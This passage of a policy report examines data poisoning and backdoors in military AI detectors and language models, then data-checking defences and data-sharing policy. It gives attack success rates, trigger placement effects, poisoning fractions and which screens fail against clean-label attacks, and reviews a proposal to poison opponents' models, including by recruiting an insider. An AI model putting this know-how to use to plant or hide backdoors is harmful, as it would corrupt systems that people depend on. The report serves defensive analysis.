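In the invented army's set, 250 images would be 0.025 per cent of the million and one per cent of what a single labeller handles. But a labeller may need to alter more than that, because a panel on a vehicle looks different with distance, angle and light, while a trigger phrase is the same characters every time. A detector must also find each object, draw a box around it and name it. It often proposes several overlapping boxes for one object, so a backdoor that changes one box may leave a correct one in place.

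Souly and colleagues also assumed that the attacker could place documents in the training data, which is plausible for text from the public web but much less so for a closed military dataset. Their result applies more directly to an army that adapts a commercial language model to summarise intelligence reports, because the army inherits the effects of any poisoned text the model's maker collected from the web.

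Experiments on detectors have had mixed results. The TNO study comes closest to the invented army's problem. Because large public sets of military images are scarce, Liezenga and colleagues collected 1,456 photographs of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They assumed an attacker who could secretly change both images and labels, so they added a small coloured patch to some of the training images and labelled the objects in those images as military trucks. They then fine-tuned two versions of YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, and tested how often a patch made the detector report a truck. The table gives the attacker's best result at each level of poisoning and the same detector's F1 score on clean images. That score, shown here out of 100, falls when a detector misses or misidentifies objects.

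| Detector | Poisoned share of training images | Success rate of the attack | Score on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | None | – | 94.2 |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 28.9% | 80.1 |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 52.2% | 71.5 |
| YOLOv10 | None | – | 94.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 10.0% | 87.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 39.4% | 79.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 49.5% | 69.1 |

An attacker would have to alter a large part of the data, and the detector would then do so badly on ordinary images that someone would probably investigate. The patch may not even have caused the errors. In many cases, the detectors mistook objects for military trucks just as frequently in images without the patch, which suggests that they had learned from the false labels in general. The researchers conclude that such attacks on detectors are underdeveloped, but warn that subtler methods already exist for classifiers, models that give a whole image a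 single label. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) reports that attacks on classifiers can succeed very often by adding a small patch to a modest fraction of the training images, without reducing accuracy on ordinary images.

Some of the higher success rates in earlier work on detectors came from counting an attack as successful even when the detector also reported the correct label. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) retested several published attacks on everyday photographs and traffic signs. One attack made three detectors apply the attacker's chosen label to over 99 per cent of the marked objects in the everyday photographs. But the detectors still reported the correct label for 45 to 76 per cent of those objects, so a person looking at the screen would often have seen both labels.

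Attacks meant to make objects disappear were even less reliable. One hid 94 per cent of the marked traffic signs from one detector but only 4 per cent from another. In photographs of real signs with a physical trigger, it hid 70 per cent from the first detector and less than 1 per cent from the second. Poisoning more of the data either didn't help much or badly damaged the detector's normal performance. Dunnett and colleagues got much more consistent results by also interfering with the training process. Their method hid between 93 and 98 per cent of the signs in digital tests where the trigger's position was fixed, and between about 60 and 85 per cent in the corresponding tests on real signs. Interfering with training requires far more access than a labeller has, but a company that trains the model for the army would have it, and so would an intruder on the training servers.

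The position and size of a trigger also matter. Liu and colleagues trained a detector with a trigger in one corner of the image, then moved the trigger to 144 different positions. The attack worked about 4 per cent of the time on average. In a separate test, they kept the trigger in its corner and changed only its size. The attack worked 87 per cent of the time at the size used in training and noticeably less often at other sizes. A drone sees vehicles from many heights and directions, which would make such a simple backdoor unreliable. This protection is limited, however, because the same paper reports an attack that works much better despite these changes.

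There is also evidence that poisoning a small share of the training data can be enough. *CIS-BA* (2025) uses an everyday arrangement, a person holding an umbrella overhead, as the trigger instead of a patch. In a test on one video with a YOLOv3 detector, the attack succeeded more often as the poisoned share grew, then levelled off once that share passed 0.9 per cent. Normal detection remained stable. This share is far below the 30 or 40 per cent in the TNO experiment, which used the same type of detector. The trigger, the images and the measure of success all differed, so there is no single reason for the gap.

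One labeller in the invented army handles 2.5 per cent of the million images, which is more than enough for an attack by the *CIS-BA* figure and far too little by TNO's. It is also unclear whether an attack depends on the share of images poisoned or the number. TNO's data set was so small that 20 per cent of it is fewer than 300 images. If the absolute number matters for detectors as it did for language models, a much larger data set would offer less protection than the percentages suggest. TNO tested only one size of military data set, so its results can't show which matters. Most of its photographs were also taken from the ground, and Liezenga and colleagues acknowledge that views from the air would be more useful for many military purposes. Detecting a vehicle that covers a few dozen pixels of drone video is a different problem from detecting one that fills half a photograph.

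The army can get a better answer by running the experiment itself. It could alter known numbers of labels in an isolated copy of its own images, retrain the detector each time, and see how many changes it takes before the detector starts missing launchers.

### Poisoning as a weapon of one's own

Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, proposes in the Lieber Institute article that the United States poison its opponents' data. He argues that this could count as covert action under Title 50 of the United States Code, which defines covert action as operations meant to influence conditions abroad without revealing the American role. Such operations require a formal decision by the president and notice to Congress. If so, poisoning could begin in peacetime, before the opponent's model reaches the battlefield.

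Conti bases his case partly on cost, since he expects poisoning to be fairly cheap for the attacker and expensive for the opponent to find and repair. An opponent who only suspects poisoning may hesitate to trust a targeting model and return to slower human decisions. Conti says corrupted examples may make misidentification more likely but can't ensure it. He thinks the most effective method would be to recruit an engineer who works on the opponent's system, though this is also the hardest and riskiest. This agrees with Anthropic's point about access and gives defenders a reason to watch insiders as closely as outside data.

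He doesn't claim that the law of armed conflict formally binds such operations in peacetime, but he would follow its principles anyway. The poisoner should target models with a military purpose and avoid those that serve civilian infrastructure. Triggers should work only in clearly defined military situations, so that the expected harm to civilians is not excessive, and each operation should bring a concrete military advantage.

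Conti raises several objections to poisoning an opponent's training data. China and Russia are developing defences, including validated data sets and methods for spotting unusual examples. They could also retaliate, and he considers the United States particularly vulnerable because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign data. An opponent may keep using a damaged model as long as it still destroys things. If that model kills civilians, the opponent could blame the United States, especially if it found signs of interference. Poisoning could also reduce trust in AI systems around the world. Conti accepts these risks, provided that lawyers and commanders keep the operations under control, because he gives more weight to national security and the lives of American service members.

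His argument is weakest in assuming that a poisoner can control the result. The attack in the TNO experiment was meant to affect only objects in images with a patch, but the detectors also mistook objects in unpatched images for military trucks. The only other objects in the set were tanks and civilian cars, so this kind of error could make a civilian car a target. Dunnett and colleagues achieved a more dependable backdoor, but their method assumes that the attacker controls the training process, and an outside power would rarely have that control over an opponent's model. The poisoner would also have little chance to test the finished model before the opponent used it, and could not withdraw the false examples once the opponent had passed the data set to an ally.

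## Checking data before it is used for training

If a contractor sends the invented army a bad batch of newly labelled drone images, the army can reject it before training much more easily than it can trace its effects in a trained model. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) advises that prevention often works better than detection for data risks.

Before adding the batch to the training set, the army approves its source, records where it came from, computes a short fingerprint of every file and signs the list of fingerprints. If the data has to move between networks, it goes through a guarded connection. People then check the labels, software scans for odd images, and the army freezes the result as a numbered version.

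### What the official guidance covers

Most of these steps appear in *AI Data Security*, guidance that the NSA and its partners issued in May 2025. Three of its ten practices apply directly to incoming data: using reliable sources and tracking provenance (the record of where data came from and who has handled or changed it), verifying that data hasn't changed in storage or transit, and requiring digital signatures on revisions. The other seven cover trusted infrastructure, data classification and access control, encryption, secure storage, privacy-preserving techniques, proper erasure of old drives, and ongoing risk assessment.

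The guidance then covers three risks. The first is in the data supply chain, where outside data may already be bad when it arrives and any model built on it may inherit the fault. The second is maliciously modified data, for which the guidance recommends using software that looks for statistical anomalies and cleaning the data again before every training run. The third is data drift, a change in incoming data that makes a model less accurate without any attack.

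Adding clean data until it outnumbers a few poisoned examples and the model "forgets" them, as the guidance suggests, may not work. In the 250-document study, much more clean text did not visibly protect language models. The speed of a change in a model's performance may also fail to distinguish drift from an attack. The guidance treats slow changes as a sign of drift and abrupt ones as a sign of an attack, but its own examples of drift include a feed that switches from miles to kilometres, which would be an abrupt change. An attacker could also cause a slow change by adding a few bad images to each batch.

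The NSA's announcement (2025) describes the guidance as critically relevant to people who run Defense Department and national security systems. However, the guidance doesn't specify how many images to inspect, what rate of missed errors or false alarms is acceptable, or how to move data between networks of different classification. It describes filtering training data for large general-purpose models as a "best-effort endeavor".

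Later documents fill few of these gaps. The US Department of Defense's guide to AI cybersecurity, DoD (2025), published in July, tells military organisations to hold suppliers to their own security standards and to obtain documents on the origin and reliability of data, but it barely addresses differences in classification. In March 2026 the Australian Cyber Security Centre revised its supply chain guidance with agencies from seven other countries, including the NSA. The revised guidance, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), lists a new section on quarantining and testing data among its changes.

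In a December 2025 law, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), Congress gave the Pentagon 180 days to write a policy on AI security and until 31 August 2026 to report on its practices. The law lists model tampering and supply chain attacks among the threats but doesn't name data poisoning. Three weeks before the deadline, the report was still due, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, and it is unclear whether Congress has received it. The law also requires a security framework for AI that the Pentagon buys, as Ferraro explains in *CMMC for AI*. Since September 2026, Pentagon software teams that use AI have also had to record the significant datasets used to generate or test their software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

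### Approving the source and recording provenance

An organisation first has to decide whether to accept a supplier's data at all. The NSA and its partners suggest requiring a formal certificate that the data contains nothing known to be compromised. A certificate covers only what the supplier knows, so the Australian centre recommends keeping outside data on isolated machines until automated tests have checked it for malicious content and signs of poisoning. Neither measure is likely to expose a dishonest employee at a reputable firm.

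Public photographs are harder to approve. Some public image sets are lists of web addresses, and if the owner of an address lets it lapse, a new owner can put a different picture there. The NSA and its partners say that an attacker can often buy control of enough of such a set to poison it for roughly $1,000, and in some cases for $60. They recommend that the list's compiler publish a fingerprint of each picture so that users can discard any that have changed.

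For web material that no one has curated, the guidance suggests trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many sites. This would exclude the only photograph of a rare launcher, which may be the picture the army lacks. Agreement between sites is also becoming weaker evidence because, as Homeland Security News Wire points out, AI can produce synthetic images and forged documents in bulk.

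Once the army accepts a batch, it records which unit filmed each image, when and where, who labelled it, who corrected the label and which program resized it. The guidance recommends keeping this provenance in a signed record that people can add to but not delete from, so that nobody can change the data without leaving a trace. Even a cropped image should get its own entry.

A good record of where data came from and who handled it exposes gaps, such as an image from a flight that doesn't appear in the unit's log, but it can't reveal that an entry was false from the start. It is most useful after someone finds a bad label, because it shows who made the label and what else that person handled.

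### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a fingerprint of a file that a program calculates from the file's contents. Changing a single pixel in an image produces a different hash. The army stores the hash when the image arrives and calculates it again later. If the two hashes differ, someone has changed the file or a disk has damaged it. A common type of hash is 32 bytes long, so the hashes for a million images need about 32 megabytes.

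An intruder who can replace an image may also be able to replace its hash. The supplier therefore signs the list of hashes with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature. The NSA and its partners want the original data signed, and every later revision signed by the person who made it. They also recommend using signatures that a future quantum computer couldn't forge. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, engineers should abort the run and audit the whole database.

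A valid signature shows that a file is unchanged since signing, but not that its content is true. The Australian centre warns that such checks miss anything done to the data before publication. If the dishonest labeller changes "launcher" to "lorry" and the contractor then signs the batch, every hash and signature will be correct. The same is true if a thief signs false data with a stolen key.

### Moving data between networks

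The contractor may work on an unclassified network while the army keeps its training set on a Secret one. Data can pass between them through a cross-domain solution, a guarded connection that inspects and filters data moving between networks of different classification. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2025) explains that such networks have different security policies because they face different threats and have different levels of trust. The filters check data against security and release rules and reduce the risk of an attack from content embedded in a file, according to the US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Cross-Domain Solutions 101*.

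These filters can stop malware inside an image file, or a Secret caption on its way to the contractor. They cannot detect that a launcher has been labelled as a lorry, because a wrongly labelled image is still a well-formed file. Nextgov's opinion article *Bridging the gap* (2025) lists safe training on untrusted data among the things cross-domain solutions can help with. That is fair with respect to network safety, but a model can still learn from poisoned images that pass the filters.

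Filtering also interferes with hashes and signatures. *Secure Cross Domain*, from the manufacturer Cubic, describes a filter that drops malformed or malicious packets from a video stream and removes sensitive text and metadata where needed. The filtered video is a different file, so the supplier's signature no longer matches it. The army should check that signature before filtering, sign the new file on the other side of the filter, and record that it came from the original. If the filter removes the time and place of filming, the army must get them from another source for the provenance record.

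Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has issued new guidance meant to make cross-domain technology simpler and more secure to adopt. Simplicity matters because staff who find the connection too slow may carry files across on a USB drive, which bypasses all the filters. A file on the Secret network with no transfer record is a sign that this has happened.

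### Checking the labels

The simplest way to check labels is to inspect a random sample. If a share f of the images have bad labels, the chance that n randomly chosen images include none of them is about (1 − f)ⁿ. Suppose 250 of the million images have bad labels, so f is 0.00025. For a 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one, the army needs (1 − 0.00025)ⁿ to be 0.05, which makes n about 12,000. If the inspector recognises only half of the bad labels, the army needs about 24,000 images for the same chance of catching one. At ten seconds an image, the smaller sample takes 33 hours to inspect and the larger one 67.

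A sample of 12,000 can show that the set has bad labels, but it contains only three of the 250 on average, which leaves 247 in the set. A clean sample also does not prove that the set is clean. If the set had only 50 bad labels, the inspectors would see none of them 55 per cent of the time.

Provenance records make finding a single bad label more useful. If the record shows which of the 40 labellers made it, inspectors can check all 25,000 of that person's images in about 69 hours. If the contractor sorted the work by vehicle type and all 250 bad labels are among one person's 2,000 launcher images, a sample of 23 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. The inspectors must draw the sample from the images the labeller was given, because a launcher labelled "lorry" is now grouped with the lorries.

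A more thorough method is to have two people label every image without seeing each other's answers. Suppose an honest labeller gets 2 per cent of images wrong. An honest second labeller would then disagree with about 245 of the 250 bad labels, but the two would also disagree on about 39,000 other images. A third person would have to settle every disagreement. The method fails if the two labellers work together or find the same image confusing.

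The army can also check labels against trusted data by mixing images it has already labelled into each person's work. If the dishonest labeller changes one launcher in eight, 20 hidden launcher images give a 93 per cent chance of catching at least one false label. The check fails if the labeller can recognise the test images or changes only launchers from one valley, and it depends on the trusted labels being right. The Australian Cyber Security Centre similarly warns that, when testing models, a poisoned reference set makes the comparison worthless.

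The table compares these methods using the same invented figures.

| Check | Images people look at | Time at ten seconds each | Bad labels found, out of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random inspection | 12,000 | 33 hours | About 3 |
| Second labeller for every image | 1,000,000, plus about 39,000 disagreements | About 2,900 hours | About 245 |
| Second labeller for launcher images only | 2,000, plus about 300 disagreements | About 6 hours | About 245, if all the bad labels are there |
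| Hidden test images | 20 for the labeller concerned | A few minutes | None directly, but a 93 per cent chance of exposing the labeller |

For this army, a second label on every launcher image is clearly worth the six hours it takes. Hidden test images take so little work that every labeller should get some. Random inspection is still necessary because it covers vehicles that nobody worried about. But none of these checks will catch a clean-label attack, because its labels are correct.

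### Screening for poisoned examples

Statistical screening may catch such attacks by searching for examples that differ from others with the same label. In activation clustering, engineers train a model on the suspect data and record its internal response to each image. If a small group of "lorry" images produces a different pattern of responses from the rest, the software flags that group. A related method, spectral signatures, flags images whose responses deviate most in a shared direction.

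How well screening works depends heavily on the attack. *RPP* (2026), a study of backdoor detection in data sets where some classes are much rarer than others, tested existing screens against ten attacks. The table shows some of the results. In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of poisoned images the screen found, and the second is the percentage of clean images it wrongly flagged. BadNets adds a patch to an image, WaNet slightly warps it, and Sleeper Agent and Narcissus are clean-label attacks.

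| Screen | BadNets | WaNet | Sleeper Agent | Narcissus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 93.1 / 5.6 | 59.6 / 8.8 | 61.3 / 5.1 | 12.1 / 8.5 |
| Activation clustering | 97.8 / 2.8 | 23.1 / 10.6 | 45.6 / 17.9 | 9.3 / 26.7 |
| CT | 93.9 / 8.7 | 92.6 / 9.5 | 82.1 / 11.2 | 22.1 / 17.5 |
| ASSET | 89.9 / 17.8 | 93.0 / 11.7 | 52.9 / 15.4 | 92.1 / 4.3 |

Against the Narcissus attack, activation clustering was worse than picking images at random, because it flagged a larger share of the clean images than of the poisoned ones. ASSET did well against Narcissus but found barely half of the images poisoned by the Sleeper Agent attack. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect can't choose the right screening method in advance, and running several methods means dealing with the false alarms from each.

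A newer method may be more consistent. *SCR* (2026), which compares suspect images with clean reference data, reports finding at least 98 per cent of poisoned images in every test, with an average false alarm rate below 2 per cent. It removed nothing from unpoisoned data sets. Its developers ran these tests themselves on standard collections of small everyday images, so results on drone video could be quite different.

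Even at those rates, most of the invented army's alarms would be false. If a screen finds 98 per cent of 250 poisoned images and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the clean images, it flags 245 poisoned images and about 20,000 clean ones, so only 1.2 per cent of its alarms are real. The screen would still be very useful, because inspecting the same number of images at random would find about five of the 250.

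Published tests usually make the task easier by poisoning far more of the data. *Proactive Disentangled Modeling of Trigger-Object Pairings for Backdoor Defense* (2025) detected over 97 per cent of poisoned images when they made up between 5 and 15 per cent of the set. In the example above, the army's 250 poisoned images make up 0.025 per cent. If they made up 5 per cent, 72 per cent of the screen's alarms would be real. Screens may also detect a smaller share of poisoned images when those images are rare. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) found this effect when testing finished models rather than data.

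Screening can also flag clean data. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports five clustering runs on 50,000 clean images, with only the random starting point of training changed between runs. Three runs flagged nothing, but the other two flagged 1,731 and 1,499 images. An army that ran the screen once could wrongly conclude that it was under attack, so it should repeat the run before accusing anyone.

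Filters for text can also miss poisoned examples. A common one flags text with high perplexity, meaning text that a language model finds hard to predict, on the assumption that poisoned text is unusual. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), such a filter found only 2.8 per cent of the poisoned examples in one set of exam questions when allowed to flag up to 5 per cent of the clean ones. Random flagging would have found about 5 per cent. The filter did worse because the poisoned texts were more predictable than the clean ones.

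The NSA and its partners recommend removing suspicious data before training, but automatic removal is risky when useful examples are rare. An image of a launcher under snow looks unusual to a detector trained mostly on images of dry plains, and deleting that image would make the detector worse at finding launchers in winter. A person should look at each flagged image before anyone removes it. Reviewing 20,000 images at ten seconds each takes about 56 hours.

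### Freezing a version without falling behind

When the checks are complete, the army freezes the data set under a version number and signs a list of every image, label and hash in it. Any later correction goes into the next version. Engineers can use the signed list to detect changes made after the checks, and the version number to identify exactly which data trained a particular model. Freezing the data also preserves any mistake that the checks missed, so the army needs a way to report errors in a frozen version.

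Checking data takes time, and relying on outdated data also does harm. If the enemy brings in a new launcher or repaints its vehicles, a detector may miss them for weeks if its update is held back until the new data has been perfectly checked. In the invented army, random inspection, second labels for launchers and a review of the flagged images would take about 96 hours of work, which ten people could finish in less than two days. The longer delays are likely to come from a shortage of security-cleared inspectors and from moving data between networks.

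The army can shorten the wait by checking small batches as they arrive. If a batch of 3,000 labels contains 250 bad ones, a random sample of 35 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. Once the batch is merged into the full set of a million, the same chance requires a sample of 12,000. Two people could also label the entire batch independently in a little over eight hours each. An attacker could respond by spreading the bad labels over a hundred batches, so the army still has to inspect the combined set.

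For an urgent batch, engineers can also train one model with the new images and one without, then compare them. The Australian centre recommends comparing models trained on different subsets of data, though it notes that this is complex and needs more resources. If the new model finds the new launcher but starts missing an old one, the batch should go back to the inspectors, and crews can keep using the previous model while they check it.

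## Deciding how widely to share the data

The invented army has now checked and frozen its million drone images, and a contractor and two allied forces still want to use them. People who argue over such requests mostly disagree about whether access should be the default, so that the data's holder must justify a refusal, or restriction should be, so that the applicant must justify the request. Researchers at Oxford propose that the data stay with its owners, who would share it under common rules.

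### Access by default

The clearest order to share data comes from the US Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now also calls itself. In a memorandum on AI strategy dated 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the armed services and other parts of the department 30 days to submit current catalogues of their data, covering every classification level and showing how to access each data set. The chief digital and AI office may order the release of any of the department's data to "cleared users with valid purpose", within security guidelines. Anyone who refuses a request from the office has seven days to justify the refusal to the under secretary for research and engineering, who can settle the matter or refer it to the deputy secretary.

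The best argument for this rule is that officers risk very little by refusing to share data. An officer may lose his post if he releases images that later leak, but if he withholds them, he will probably never learn which launchers a better detector would have found. Officers in that position will refuse too often, and a deadline with an appeal encourages them to share more.

Withholding data can also end in disaster. By March 2000 the CIA had learned that one al-Qaeda member had a US visa and that another had flown to Los Angeles. It didn't have them put on a watchlist until August 2001, and the next month both took part in the attacks of 11 September. The commission that investigated the attacks wanted the government to replace "need to know" with "need to share".

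Hegseth wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means that an AI system does what people intend, so he is comparing the risks of delay with those of AI that doesn't work as intended, rather than with those of leaked data. He comes closer to addressing leaks when he lists "blockers to data sharing" among the things to eliminate and tells officials to weigh risks as if they were at war. He doesn't estimate the harm a leak would do, or the harm already done by refusals to share data.

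Later policy takes the same approach. A companion memorandum creates a War Data Platform to standardise how AI programs access data, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's briefing *Department Of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The navy plans an "AI War Council" that would approve wartime changes to sharing and classification rules in advance, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. In October Andrew Mapes, the second-ranking official in the digital and AI office, said leaders expect that "you are going to share your data", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026).

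Progress on the catalogues is harder to see. In a data strategy cleared for release in April, more than two months after Hegseth's deadline, the Department of the Air Force (2026) admitted that poor tagging and cataloguing had left most of its data impossible to find or reach. It also described the wider department's 2026 data strategy as "pending", and that strategy does not appear to have been published yet.

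### Restriction by default

The push to share after 2001 gave many more people access to each secret. The State Department, for example, made diplomatic cables available on SIPRNet, the military's Secret-level network. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq with a legitimate account, copied more than 700,000 documents and gave them to WikiLeaks. The documents included military reports from Iraq and Afghanistan and about 250,000 cables. The State Department then cut its cable database off from the network.

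In April 2023 the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. He had posted Top Secret intelligence, some of it about the war in Ukraine, to a group on the chat service Discord. Teixeira held a clearance so that he could maintain computer networks, and he used it to read reports that had nothing to do with his job.

Authorised readers can leak a file without breaking in, which is why their number matters so much to people who favour restriction. Suppose one cleared user in a million leaks in any given year. If 5,000 people can read a file, the chance that at least one of them leaks it that year is about 0.5 per cent. If 500,000 people can read it, the chance is about 39 per cent. Background checks would have to screen out about 99 per cent of the leakers in the larger group to reduce its risk to that of the smaller one.

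A leak also cannot be undone, whereas a commander who wrongly refuses a request for data can grant it the next day. AI programmes increase the danger because a training set gathers in one place data that used to be spread across 20 units, and a catalogue of all the data would help a disloyal analyst find what is worth stealing.

Manning's leak is stronger evidence for restricting access than Teixeira's, because the network let an analyst in Iraq read cables from embassies around the world. Teixeira was already breaking the need-to-know rule, and the Air Force's inspector general found that several people in his unit had seen signs of what he was doing and failed to report it in full. A stricter rule would not have helped if his unit had enforced it just as badly.

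The argument that data can be shared later but never taken back is also weaker near the front. A launcher's position is no use to a drone crew a day late, and the launcher may have fired by then.

Restricting data also makes everyday work harder. *Ethical, legal, and social challenges of data economy in defence* (Kot, Nebe and Taddeo, 2025) describes US officials who often need case-by-case approval from disclosure officers and data owners before they can share data with an ally. Where classified systems have no cloud connection, staff often have to carry or send the data manually.

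People who lack a convenient secure channel may use an insecure one. The Pentagon's inspector general found that Defence Secretary Hegseth broke the rules by discussing a coming strike in Yemen on the commercial app Signal, The Record reports. In a separate report, the same office concluded that the department had no secure messaging platform suited to coordinating sensitive operations. Hegseth was entitled to the information, so sharing it with fewer people would not have prevented the violation unless he had been excluded.

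### Common rules for data that stays with its owners

Kot and colleagues treat battlefield data as what economists call a club good, something members can share without using it up and can keep from everyone else. Many developers can train on the same drone images, but the images lose much of their value once the enemy has them too. Because soldiers and bystanders alike can record what happens on a battlefield, states have to restrict the data deliberately. Kot and colleagues therefore want defence ministries to act as club managers, who decide who belongs and on what conditions, to what standard members must keep the data, and what happens to those who misuse it.

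They advise against pooling everything in a single store, where sensitive and harmless files mix and a breach is hard to contain. They prefer a "data mesh", in which each part of the organisation keeps and checks its own data, lists it in a shared catalogue and follows common rules on security and format. The US Air Force has adopted a version of this. A general or a senior civilian oversees each of its data domains, and users will be able to see what data exists in a single catalogue, subject to need to know. The Air Force also hopes to replace improvised connections between pairs of systems, which it blames for needless copies of data and security problems.

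Dividing the data limits the damage from a single theft. Suppose an army has 20 units, each unit keeps only the 50,000 images it filmed, and each has a 1 per cent chance of a theft in any year. The chance of at least one theft in a year is still about 18 per cent, but each theft takes only a twentieth of the images. On average, the army would lose about 1 per cent of its images a year. If every unit held the full million, the army would have the same 18 per cent chance of losing all of them.

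An authorised insider who can query all 20 units can still collect the whole set. Owners may also neglect a catalogue that mainly benefits other people, or use their control to refuse requests as often as before. A mesh doesn't settle disputes between owners and applicants. Hegseth's memorandum also calls for federated catalogues, in which each service maintains its own linked catalogue, but it lets a central office order a release. Kot and colleagues suggest transparent arbitration and a separate body to oversee how the data is collected and used. Much of the evidence about how such systems perform is classified, so they rely on a review of policies, technical literature and ethics, and nobody outside government can say how much safer a mesh is in practice.

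A review of Western policies found that the armed forces all valued battlefield data, but only Germany, Britain and the United States had published policies for controlling it. NATO had no specific policy on managing it. In 2024 the alliance began a pilot project to connect data held by members, industry and universities, with an emphasis on common standards and a shared view of events. Britain's 2021 data strategy requires contractors to follow data-sharing protocols, but doesn't specify whether others may use the results to develop AI. According to the same strategy, suppliers hold much of the ministry's data, which makes it hard to reach or reuse.

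Even if NATO countries agree on a file format, they don't all have the same privacy laws, and they may differ on whom they count as a combatant. An image labelled "fighter" under one country's rules may show someone whom another country counts as a civilian. Common rules therefore have to cover what labels mean as well as who may see the data.

### What the US defence act requires

Congress had passed some security requirements three weeks before Hegseth signed his memorandum. In section 1512 of the defence act for fiscal 2026, it ordered an AI security policy, due by 16 June 2026, 180 days after the act became law. The policy must address model tampering and data leakage, and set standards for testing and monitoring AI systems against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation", according to AGORA's copy of the text. Congress also ordered a review, which must cover staff use of unauthorised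 AI software and ways to reduce the exposure of data.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys, covering poisoned supplies of data, insiders, tampering, and the theft or accidental exposure of AI systems and their data. The definition includes the data used to develop a system, so it would apply to a set of drone images held by a contractor. Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists poisoning and unauthorised access under section 1512, but the enacted text of that section mentions neither, and section 1513 deals with access only as exposure or theft.

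Section 1513 also has a looser timetable, with a 180-day deadline for a progress report to Congress but none for the framework itself. When the department turns the framework into rules for contractors, it must weigh the harm of slowing AI development against the benefit of better security.

Neither the policy nor the framework appears to be public. Ferraro expected the framework to reach contractors partly through the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification programme, but on 13 July the Pentagon suspended that programme's second phase, which was due to begin in November, the Washington Examiner reports. Meanwhile, under software rules in force since September, staff may enter non-public information only into approved AI tools on the department's own systems, and suppliers of tools for developing proprietary software must guarantee that they will not train outside models on government data,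 according to MeriTalk.

Specialists disagree about how closely Congress and the Pentagon agree. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, thinks they agree on cybersecurity but not on other kinds of caution, and notes that Hegseth speaks of AI "employed securely". Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, contrast the balancing in section 1513 with a memorandum that puts speed first. They think Congress may have to press the Pentagon to do the balancing properly.

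Hegseth's memorandum also sets up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive only non-statutory requirements, so it can't set aside sections 1512 and 1513. But until the department issues the policy and the framework, an official deciding on a request gets little practical help from either section.

Congress may add more rules. Basumallik and colleagues report that the House and Senate drafts of the 2027 act, still under negotiation in July, address the reporting of AI incidents and vulnerabilities. A draft from a panel of the House Armed Services Committee combines such a reporting programme with a framework for deploying models rapidly. On 29 September two senators introduced a separate bill that would require the largest AI suppliers to report acute national security risks within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*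 (2026).

### Deciding on a request

An officer in the invented army can't wait for those rules, so she needs her own procedure. She first finds out who owns the data, which may not be the army. Kot and colleagues explain that under US law the government generally gets unlimited rights in a product's technical data only if it paid for all of the development. If a private company paid for part of it, the government's rights can be much narrower. An ally that supplied some of the images will normally expect a say before anyone else gets them.

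She then asks what the recipient will do with the data. "Train a better detector" is specific enough to show that the contractor needs images and labels but not the names of the units that filmed them, while "support AI development" could cover almost anything. The army can also check later use of the data against a narrow purpose.

How widely to share data also depends on how long it will stay sensitive. A launcher's position may be worth stealing for twenty minutes, while a set of training images can be useful to the enemy for years because it shows which vehicles the detector has rarely seen. Kot and colleagues recommend separate rules for live tactical data, which they treat as high-security, and for the aggregated data that armies use for planning and training AI. Their distinction is useful, but live data needs that protection only briefly, and after a day, losing the training set would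 usually do more damage.

Data that quickly goes out of date can still reveal a lasting secret. If artillery hits a launcher that no drone could have seen, the enemy may realise that someone is reading its radio traffic. A year of a unit's past positions can also show which roads it prefers and how long it takes to react. The officer should therefore consider what a recipient could infer from the data, especially in bulk.

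Sharing a reduced version of the data often removes most of the danger. The army can blur locations, leave out its own vehicles or pass on a conclusion without its source. The officer should ask the applicant what the reduced version would lose, and test the answer where she can. If a detector trained on images without locations performs as well as one trained with them, the contractor doesn't need the locations.

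Someone must be able to overrule her. Under Hegseth's memorandum, appeals go to the under secretary for research and engineering, whom a companion memorandum made the department's single chief technology officer. An official with that job has more reason to worry about slow development than about a compromised informant. Hegseth's memorandum also requires officials to justify a refusal but not a release. The invented army could correct this by recording reasons for both and letting whoever is responsible for protecting a source appeal against a release. For urgent tactical requests, a duty officer should decide within minutes, and someone else can review the decision afterwards.

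Every approval to share data needs an end date, because contracts end, analysts change jobs and an ally's government may change. An end date has little effect on copies that have already left the army's systems, which is a reason to give people access to the data without giving them a copy.

The table applies the procedure to some invented requests.

| Request | How long it stays sensitive | What a reduced version would lose | Decision | When access ends |
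|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drone crew wants a launcher's position | Minutes to hours | Nothing the crew needs, if only the source is missing | Send the position at once, without the source | When the launcher moves or is destroyed |
| The contractor wants the million images | Years | Perhaps some accuracy by region, if locations are missing | Allow training in an enclave, without unit names or locations | When the contract finishes |
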